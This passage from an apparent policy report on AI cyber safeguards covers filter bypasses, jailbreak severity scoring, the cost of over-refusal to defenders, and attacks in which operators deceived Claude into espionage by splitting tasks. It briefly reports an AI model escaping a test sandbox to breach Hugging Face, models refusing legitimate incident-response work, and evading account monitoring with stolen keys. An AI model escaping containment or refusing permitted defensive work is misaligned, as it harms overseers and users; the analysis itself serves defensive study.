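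Skill seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 and none worked, but AISI's experts developed their own jailbreak for single questions in only a few hours. A filter trained on known attacks should stop them, so AISI's result is the better guide to what a capable attacker could do. AISI cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took does not measure the filters' relative strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

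Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, long enough for the company to detect an attacker and respond, though it did not expect them to be perfect. The results roughly match that expectation. AISI had partial success after two to three days, and Trajectory Labs completed one serious task after five days of adapting an attack that had worked on an earlier version. A criminal group or a government could easily spend longer on an attack.

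### The bypass of June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Within days, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 using only prompts, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A separate report from researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. They found a way past the safeguards that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one.

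After learning of the report, the US government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also found the flaws that Fable 5 had identified. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. The company concluded that the bypass had exposed only the kind of routine defensive work that the safety margin blocks as a precaution.

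If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get, and the order took Fable 5 away from all its users over output that cheaper models could match. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. The comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is weaker evidence about what the same technique might have gotten from the model on harder targets.

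Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon reported, and says the technique now fails in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't show how well the classifier would work against a new technique. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

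### Scoring how much a jailbreak matters

The trouble in June arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Software flaws have had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic has drafted an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

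A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept secret gets zero.

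The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it, for instance if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month would get a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would get a rating of zero today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

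By this standard, the Amazon bypass would score zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. Old jailbreaks also become less serious on this scale as other models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's cyber ranges in December 2026. A jailbreak that gave someone Fable 5's full skill at attacking simulated networks would therefore have added less to what attackers could already do in December than in June.

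That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the baseline keeps rising, as it does with Moonshot's principle of staying behind the best closed models. The skill available to attackers can keep growing even if each failure gets a low score.

Adding up the axis scores may also rank a less dangerous jailbreak above a more dangerous one. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a public jailbreak that is easy to use and works on everything but gives only a small advantage could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret one that gives expert-level help on some targets but is hard to use could score 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7. The second might well be more dangerous in the hands of a government. Reviewers could raise its level, but that would depend on their judgment, which the scale was meant to make less important. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism.

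### OpenAI's and Google's filters

The filters OpenAI described in 2025 also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage identifies the topic, and a classifier that needs more compute runs only when the topic is dangerous. In biology, for example, the first stage only checks whether the text is about biology. Anthropic's probe instead checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak from the start. Checking the topic is easier for a small classifier than detecting harm, but it is less helpful in cyber, where much of the traffic from programmers would count as on topic.

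OpenAI relies on access control as well as filters for its strongest models. When it announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, it said the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If ordinary users get little offensive help, it is hard to tell how much of that is due to the filters, because Astra itself also applies stricter refusals to those users.

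In OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on advanced hacking requests, the system-level safeguards stopped about a quarter of the few requests that the model would otherwise have completed, which gives a rough idea of how much they add. They should matter more against someone who has found a way past the model's refusals. In SecureBio's outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the full safeguards made up for an early version's weak refusals, which supports this, though only for biology.

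In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google's researchers tested their filters specifically on offensive cyber requests and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. This is a serious problem in cyber, because a coding agent may read thousands of lines before it does anything suspicious. New probe designs helped with long prompts, but the probes also needed varied training examples to work well across different kinds of conversation. As at Anthropic, combining a probe with a language model that reads the text gave the best results for the money. Google has since used such probes in Gemini. The two companies' agreement on the basic design is mild evidence that it is a good one, but little evidence of how either filter would do against AISI's experts.

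### Changing a filter after release

A filter's main advantage over training-time safeguards is that the developer can change it in days or weeks. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the export controls, without retraining Fable 5. It has also loosened filters, updating Fable 5's biology filter so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it and allowing Fable 5.1, a later version, to look for flaws in source code.

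Filters also let a company release one model on different terms to different people. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to vetted defenders and Fable 5 to everyone else. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Fable 5 as the first step in widening access to models of this class.

The main weakness of these filters is that the model behind them keeps its full capability, which becomes available if the filter fails. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections may slow attackers down but are unlikely to stop the most determined ones. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced full exploits ten times as often as Opus 4.8. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give an attacker most of that added capability at once, and a thief who took the weights would get all of it.

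An attacker who got past the filters on Opus 5 would still have a model that is worse at writing exploits than an attacker who got past the filters on Fable 5. This is the best argument for combining filters with restrained training, even though the restraint seems to achieve little by itself.

Filters that look at one exchange at a time also have trouble detecting attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic initially required all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, partly so it could look for such attacks afterwards, but business customers often don't want a supplier to store their data. In September 2026 the company introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*).

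A discovery in late 2026 shows why it helps to be able to change a safeguard quickly. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The only cryptography research in Anthropic's July list of cyber uses was protocol testing, classed as low-risk. Both companies are now speeding up safeguards to stop people from using their commercial and internal models to attack cryptography, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026).

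Developers couldn't have filtered the training data for these weaknesses, because nobody knew about them, and filtering out mathematics in general would have ruined the models for many other purposes. A runtime filter can target the new danger directly. It mainly has to hold until the world has moved to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, but other organisations may take much longer. Filters at these two companies also don't stop someone who finds the same weaknesses with another developer's model.

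## What each kind of safeguard costs legitimate users

Runtime filters are easy to update, but they interrupt legitimate users. Trained refusals turn away some of the same users, and a model not trained in a skill can't help anyone with it. Filters draw most of the complaints, largely because attacks are rare among ordinary requests.

### Why most alarms are false

Take a hypothetical filter that checks 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

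malicious requests flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

harmless requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

share of alarms that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

The filter stops 99 of 100 attacks and interrupts about 10,000 harmless requests. Catching the last attack would hardly help. For half of the flagged requests to be attacks, the filter would have to flag only about one harmless request in 10,000. Anthropic's newest filter for weapons flagged one in 2,000 real queries, and even at that rate this filter would raise about five false alarms for every attack it caught.

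The hypothetical filter could still be worth using. It interrupts 101 harmless requests for each attack it stops, so it prevents more harm than it causes if an attack does more than 101 times as much harm as an interruption, as ransomware in a hospital easily would.

False alarms fall very unevenly across users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of a million requests, and all 10,000 false alarms fall on the 20,000 requests about security. The filter would then interrupt half of all security requests and no others. The 1% average is therefore a poor guide to how often a security professional would be interrupted.

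### What the published counts measure

The launch figure of under 5% for Fable 5, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is a percentage of whole sessions. The model's figures on coding tests are much higher. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that went through the model's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, hit a refusal and fell back partway through. In Anthropic's run of Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, Fable 5's filters flagged 42% of calls to the model, while Opus 5's flagged 5%.

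| Model and figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, under 5% | Sessions with any fallback, on all filtered subjects |
| Fable 5, 20.9% | Terminal-Bench trials with a fallback |
| Fable 5, 42%, and Opus 5, 5% | Calls flagged during Frontier-Bench |
| Opus 5, about 85% fewer than Fable 5 | Expected interventions by the cyber filter, estimated from Anthropic's tests |
| Fable 5.1, about 60% fewer than Fable 5 | Cyber interventions per Claude Code session, on average |

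The under-5% and 42% figures are compatible because a session can contain many calls. Frontier-Bench's long engineering tasks are also very different from most sessions and contain far more that could trigger a filter. One passage may also cause many calls to be flagged, because the filter checks everything the model reads, including earlier messages.

The drop from 42% to 5% on Frontier-Bench is an 88% reduction, close to the 85% Anthropic expected for Opus 5. The match is reassuring, but Anthropic's estimate may be based partly on the same run, and neither figure comes from customers' actual use.

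Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says both that Claude Code users can expect 60% fewer interventions and that the filter blocks 60% fewer false positives. These are different quantities, because an intervention can be correct. The two reductions would be about equal if nearly all interventions were mistakes, as in the hypothetical example. The improvement also came partly from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software flaws, so the new filter allows requests for this that the old one blocked on purpose.

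None of these figures gives the share of alarms that are real. Anthropic's billing rules offer a small clue about cyber. The company charges for some requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, but only in biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that false positives are rarest in those categories, which don't include cyber. The same page warns users to expect "high fallback rates" on cybersecurity tasks with Fable.

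### What fallbacks do to ordinary coding

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap between their scores is a fairly direct measure of how much Fable's stricter filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 completing the cyber tasks that the filter redirected. Fable 5.1 therefore solved about one-twelfth fewer tasks than Mythos 5.1. Terminal-Bench tests general command-line work, so this loss mostly affects programmers and administrators rather than attackers.

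A strict enough filter can make a stronger model less useful to users than a weaker one. Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test and Opus 5 scored 52.3%, although Anthropic describes Fable 5 as more intelligent. Opus 5 may be better at this kind of work, but Opus 4.8 also had to do some of it in Fable 5's place. For the same reason, Opus 5's first place on Frontier-Bench doesn't prove that it is better at programming.

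The loss can also be small. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, another test of AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that fell back to it, and the combined score was 22.0%. Those figures imply that about 15% of the tasks fell back, yet the combined score was less than a point below Fable 5's score on its own tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the filters cut Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56%, but that drop presumably came from the biology and chemistry filters, which were very broad at launch.

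Benchmark scores don't measure some of the inconvenience to users. When a filter triggers a fallback to a weaker model in one of Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. If the flagged text is still in the conversation, switching back may trigger the filter again. Files and search results can also trigger it, so a user may lose the stronger model because of something another person wrote.

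### Complaints from security professionals

Fable 5's cyber filter annoyed security professionals within a day of its launch in June 2026. Valentina Palmiotti, whom SC Media identifies as head of X-Force Offensive Research at IBM, wrote that it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo said that asking for secure code was enough to trigger a downgrade. Another researcher reported the same result after asking for a code review.

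Suiche thought the filter was looking for keywords. Anthropic's published design uses a probe and a second classifier, but a probe trained to be cautious could easily block requests just for mentioning "security". The complaint about secure code is the most worrying of these, because the filter may have discouraged people from asking for safer programs. Suiche was also fairly forgiving, saying that it was better to start with too many blocks and relax them later, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

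These are individual reports, so they can't show how often the filter made mistakes, but they fit the company's admission that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

Defenders also objected to how the government treated the bypass that led to the export controls. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and said they involved prompts meant to support defensive work. Security teams use proof-of-concept exploits to check that a patch works, so a rule that treats every such program as an attack makes patches harder to test.

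Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Some customers seem to have responded by moving work elsewhere. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

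### Hugging Face's incident in July 2026

Hugging Face, the site for sharing models, found an AI agent inside its systems in July. To work out what the agent had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and that the safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

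The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems.

Hugging Face did not name the models that had blocked it. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes one from a leading US company. Open Source For You (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 as models that declined such work, but it isn't clear how the magazine knew. The account therefore doesn't show which company's safeguards failed, or whether a filter or the model itself blocked Hugging Face.

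Incident response is about the hardest case for a content filter, because responders submit real attack material for a legitimate reason. A threshold loose enough to let them through would also let through people who submit the same commands in order to use them. Information about who is asking would help much more than a looser threshold.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an incident. The practical point is hard to dispute, though Delangue has an interest in it because his business is built on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, went further and argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

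Sacks's argument is fairly strong for log analysis. If a free model can do the work, blocking that work on other models delays defenders and barely slows an attacker. The argument doesn't justify lifting limits on tasks that only the best closed models can do, such as writing exploits for a well-defended browser. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

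That advice is easier for an AI company to follow than for most organisations. In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether a victim without expensive hardware could do the same. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough. But a clinic or a town council is unlikely to have those computers, or anyone who can set them up.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its own models had caused the breach after escaping a test sandbox, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Open Source For You reported that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme.

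### Trusted access at Anthropic

Trusted access tries to add information about who is asking, which a content filter lacks. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, which cover the company's newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Before that, it had a single tier that covered only Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
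|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and study of the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

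Individuals applying for Defense Access need a paid plan and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication. Red Team Access also requires background checks and control of the devices that staff use. A testing firm must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. A small firm without these can qualify if it is at least a year old, employs two certified testers and can document recent work.

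Every tier bars some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic also keeps data from everyone enrolled to look for misuse, unless their organisation is exempt. Ordinary Opus 5 customers face no such requirement, so some vetted defenders give up privacy in return for fewer blocks. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on permitted work.

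Defense Access would have covered what Hugging Face needed, but two days is a long time to wait with an intruder in the network. To have access in time, an organisation would have to apply before it had any pressing reason to, and large companies with security staff are the most likely to do that.

### Trusted access at OpenAI

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme had three levels in May 2026: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for more specialised work. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with a publicly known flaw. The ordinary model wouldn't write a proof of concept but offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether the installed version was affected. The model for verified defenders wrote the proof of concept and tried it on a local test server.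 Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would help run it against a live system.

Verified defenders could also use GPT-5.5 to analyse malware and reverse-engineer compiled programs. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. It also required stronger phishing protection for defenders' accounts, since anyone who stole an account would gain its permissions.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, and Daybreak Red, for advanced research and authorised attacks. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, but this barely raised the share of advanced hacking requests the model completed, because the model's own refusals remained. Many of these requests, such as those for tests on live systems, are highly dual-use, so ordinary defenders may not need the model to complete them. People whose job is to carry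 out authorised attacks would gain almost nothing from the removal of the filters.

### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers can get Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals, but penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which only organisations can have. New firms have trouble qualifying if they have neither a year of trading nor a recognised credential. People on free plans can't apply at all, which probably excludes many students and volunteers who maintain open-source software.

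Legitimate users can also be excluded because of their location or customers, regardless of skill. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government, and at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. A power company outside the United States may need the same protection as an American one but wait longer for the tools.

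Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude on a client's network needs separate permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. Axios reports that OpenAI, by contrast, lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its Daybreak models into their products and services. A small business that can afford such a product could then benefit without applying for approval itself.

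All this gives two AI companies a good deal of influence over who can compete in security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that a competitive advantage that once came from talent, data and infrastructure now also comes from access to models. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's scheme can reapply after seven days, but the company has sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

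### What training-time safeguards cost

Trained refusals can be only a small obstacle for ordinary users, judging by Opus 5's record on legitimate requests in Claude Code. They are a bigger obstacle for vetted experts, because a company can't switch off trained refusals as it can a filter. OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to get around the refusals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that even a specialised model can refuse legitimate work. The previous one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3% of advanced requests, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and researchers complained of persistent refusals. However, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. Vetted defenders may therefore have to choose between fewer refusals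 and more detailed reports. The adjustable refusals in GPT-6 Astra may reduce the need for a separate model.

A capability missing from the model is harder to restore for legitimate users than one blocked by filters. Verified defenders got a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions on the day it launched, but loosening filters can't make up for practice at writing exploits that the model never had. Anthropic can offer those customers a Mythos model instead. Until removable modules are ready for use, a developer with only one advanced model would have to train another or teach a second copy the missing material. Defenders can retrain an open-weight model themselves, though attackers can do the same.

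The effect on general coding is poorly measured, both in the filtering experiments and in the released models. Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are excellent at programming, so leaving out cyber tasks can't have done severe damage. But there are no coding scores for unrestrained versions, so a loss of two or three percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

The filter lowers scores on Terminal-Bench by about five points, and this is the only drawback for ordinary programmers that anyone has measured well. Light restraint in training seems to hinder them less, but it also seems to prevent much less misuse.

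### How a weaker model can have a looser filter

A developer can let more requests through when the model behind the filter is less dangerous. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Anthropic gave it a filter "proportionally less restrictive" than Fable 5's. This filter lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and the search for flaws in binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code.

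This division helps defenders, who usually have the source code of the programs they maintain. An attacker who targets commercial software often has only the binary. But attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital with an old device may have no source code to check. OpenAI treats analyzing binaries as ordinary defensive work for verified users.

Holding back cyber tasks during training may have done little to make Opus 5 safe without a filter. But if it kept the model's exploit skill even somewhat lower, it may have helped make its looser filter acceptable, a benefit that exploit tests don't measure. Every user who checks their own code gains from the looser filter, while the loss of exploit skill affects a much smaller group, some of whom can get access to a Mythos model.

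It is uncertain how much of the looser filter is due to the training. Anthropic says that its safeguards match a model's capabilities, but it does not say that leaving cyber tasks out of training allowed it to relax them. In September, Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code too, although that model shared its weights with Mythos 5.1, the most capable model at hacking that the company had released. Better classifiers and more experience can evidently allow a looser filter without a weaker model.

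In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber skill, and that the model's filter is more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. If the two published reductions in interventions were comparable, 100 interventions on Fable 5 would correspond to about 40 on Fable 5.1 and 15 on Opus 5.

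## Recorded attacks and the safeguards the attackers met

The safeguards burden legitimate users in order to hinder attackers. In the best-documented attacks, trained refusals did not stop the attackers. Developers usually stopped them by monitoring and banning their accounts, often after the attackers had already broken into someone's network.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

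People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The group wrote little malware and relied mostly on freely available security tools.

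Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators misled it about who they were and what the work was for. They also gave it pieces of the operation that looked legitimate on their own. Refusals and filters on single exchanges work poorly against this tactic.

Account monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests, eventually caught the group. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, far faster than a person could. Anthropic says the sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified victims. By the time monitoring ended the campaign, the group had already entered some organisations.

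Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. These mistakes reflected the model's limited ability, not a safeguard, and better models are likely to make fewer of them.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cyber cases involved very different attackers:

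| Attackers | What they did | How the safeguards fared |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, and stole mailboxes and identity records | Anthropic disrupted the operation after the thefts |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Stole companies' data and demanded payment | Anthropic banned their accounts, but they also used stolen ones |
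| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations and searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Anthropic banned their accounts after several break-ins |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political and related targets | Stolen access lasted a month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model | Access controls on that model held |

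In the first four cases, despite refusals and filters, the attackers got enough help to succeed at least some of the time. Anthropic says little about how often Claude refused them, so it is hard to tell whether the safeguards slowed them down.

The Chinese-speaking group's automated search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. This research is the most troubling for safeguards that judge content, because security companies do the same research to get flaws fixed. The group also tried to exploit such equipment at several governments' offices.

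The ShinyHunters cases show that monitoring has little time to work. One intruder went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next day would have been too late for that company, though it could protect the next victim.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is mildly encouraging evidence for Fable 5's strict filters, especially because the company kept those models' traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. But Fable 5 was on sale for only about nine weeks of the period. The attackers also had little reason to try to get past stricter filters, because they were doing well enough with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which had looser safeguards.

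Anthropic picked these unusual cases because they were notable or new. It separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had both helped find them. The company used the results to extend its probes to more kinds of high-risk behaviour, so monitoring can also improve the filters.

### Stolen and resold access

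A banned attacker can regain access through someone else's account. Programs usually connect to a closed model with an API key, a kind of password that also identifies the account to bill. Customers sometimes accidentally leave keys in public code or in apps, and criminals search for them on a large scale. Anthropic describes a market in which brokers sell stolen keys to unauthorised resellers, who replace each key when it runs out.

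An attacker can sell a stolen key or use it to get free computing power, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says the thieves took these keys from its customers and did not break into its own systems.

Resold access to stolen accounts defeats identity checks, because the developer no longer knows who is making a request. The model can still refuse the request and the filter can still block it, as they would for the owner. Checking identity documents at sign-up doesn't help, because the real customer passed that check. Account history becomes misleading because it mixes the owner's work with the attacker's, and an attacker with keys to several accounts can split an operation so that each account shows only a small part of it. Banning the account cuts off an innocent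 customer while the attacker moves to another key.

A stolen key from a trusted access scheme would be even worse, since it comes with looser restrictions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends replacing permanent machine credentials in general with temporary ones that permit only specific tasks. A stolen key with these limits would be worth much less to a reseller.

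Attackers also quickly target places where companies store many keys. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers took less than 36 hours to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI models, and targeted databases that held keys to AI providers.

Buyers of cheap access can also be victims. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' real Claude credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

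### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed this largely to attack frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, many of them designed for authorised security testing, give a model hacking tools and keep it working through the steps of an attack.

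The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. The frameworks searched more thoroughly than people do, learned from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy on the network and so fairly easy to detect, though the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two accounts may be compatible, because attackers can increase the damage they do while exploiting only old flaws.

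The FBI followed on 5 December with a warning that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. Both agencies singled out a framework called Artex. According to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, the FBI named neither victims nor culprits, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

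The FBI describes how to recognise Artex on a network but doesn't say which models were running inside it. A framework can work with many models, so its name doesn't show whether the attackers had to get past any safeguard.

If the attackers used resold access to a closed model, its developer could still have refused, filtered or noticed their requests. If they ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no deployment-time safeguards applied, including account bans. A hosting company could monitor attackers who rent an open model from it, but they can switch to another host or download the model.

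The NCSC gave no breakdown between open models and resold access. One would be useful because developers of closed models can reduce resale with better checks, but changes to their own filters will not affect someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model that refused none of AISI's tasks.

### How long defenders have

Two organisations have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, and AISI said in December 2026 that this had broadly held. The research group Epoch AI gives six to seven months as of October on its findings page *Open-weight models*. The estimates differ mainly in their lower bound.

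How much this head start helps defenders depends on how quickly people repair their systems. Suppose a new closed model takes one month to find a flaw in a widely used program. The maintainers need two months to write, test and release a fix, and a careful customer installs it a month later. That customer is safe after four months, which is AISI's shortest estimate of how long an open model could take to catch up. A customer who takes six months to install the fix would be exposed for five months, or for two if the open model took seven months to catch up.

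Publishing a fix can shorten the time further, because the change shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A model that is months behind at finding flaws can therefore still be good enough to exploit flaws that others have found. Defenders need to release and install a fix very soon after its code becomes public.

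The delay no longer protects against the attacks that the NCSC described. Attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with models they could get cheaply, so keeping the newest closed models from them would have made little difference. The delay gives more protection against harder attacks that only the best models can carry out, such as those on well-defended networks.

### What the records leave out

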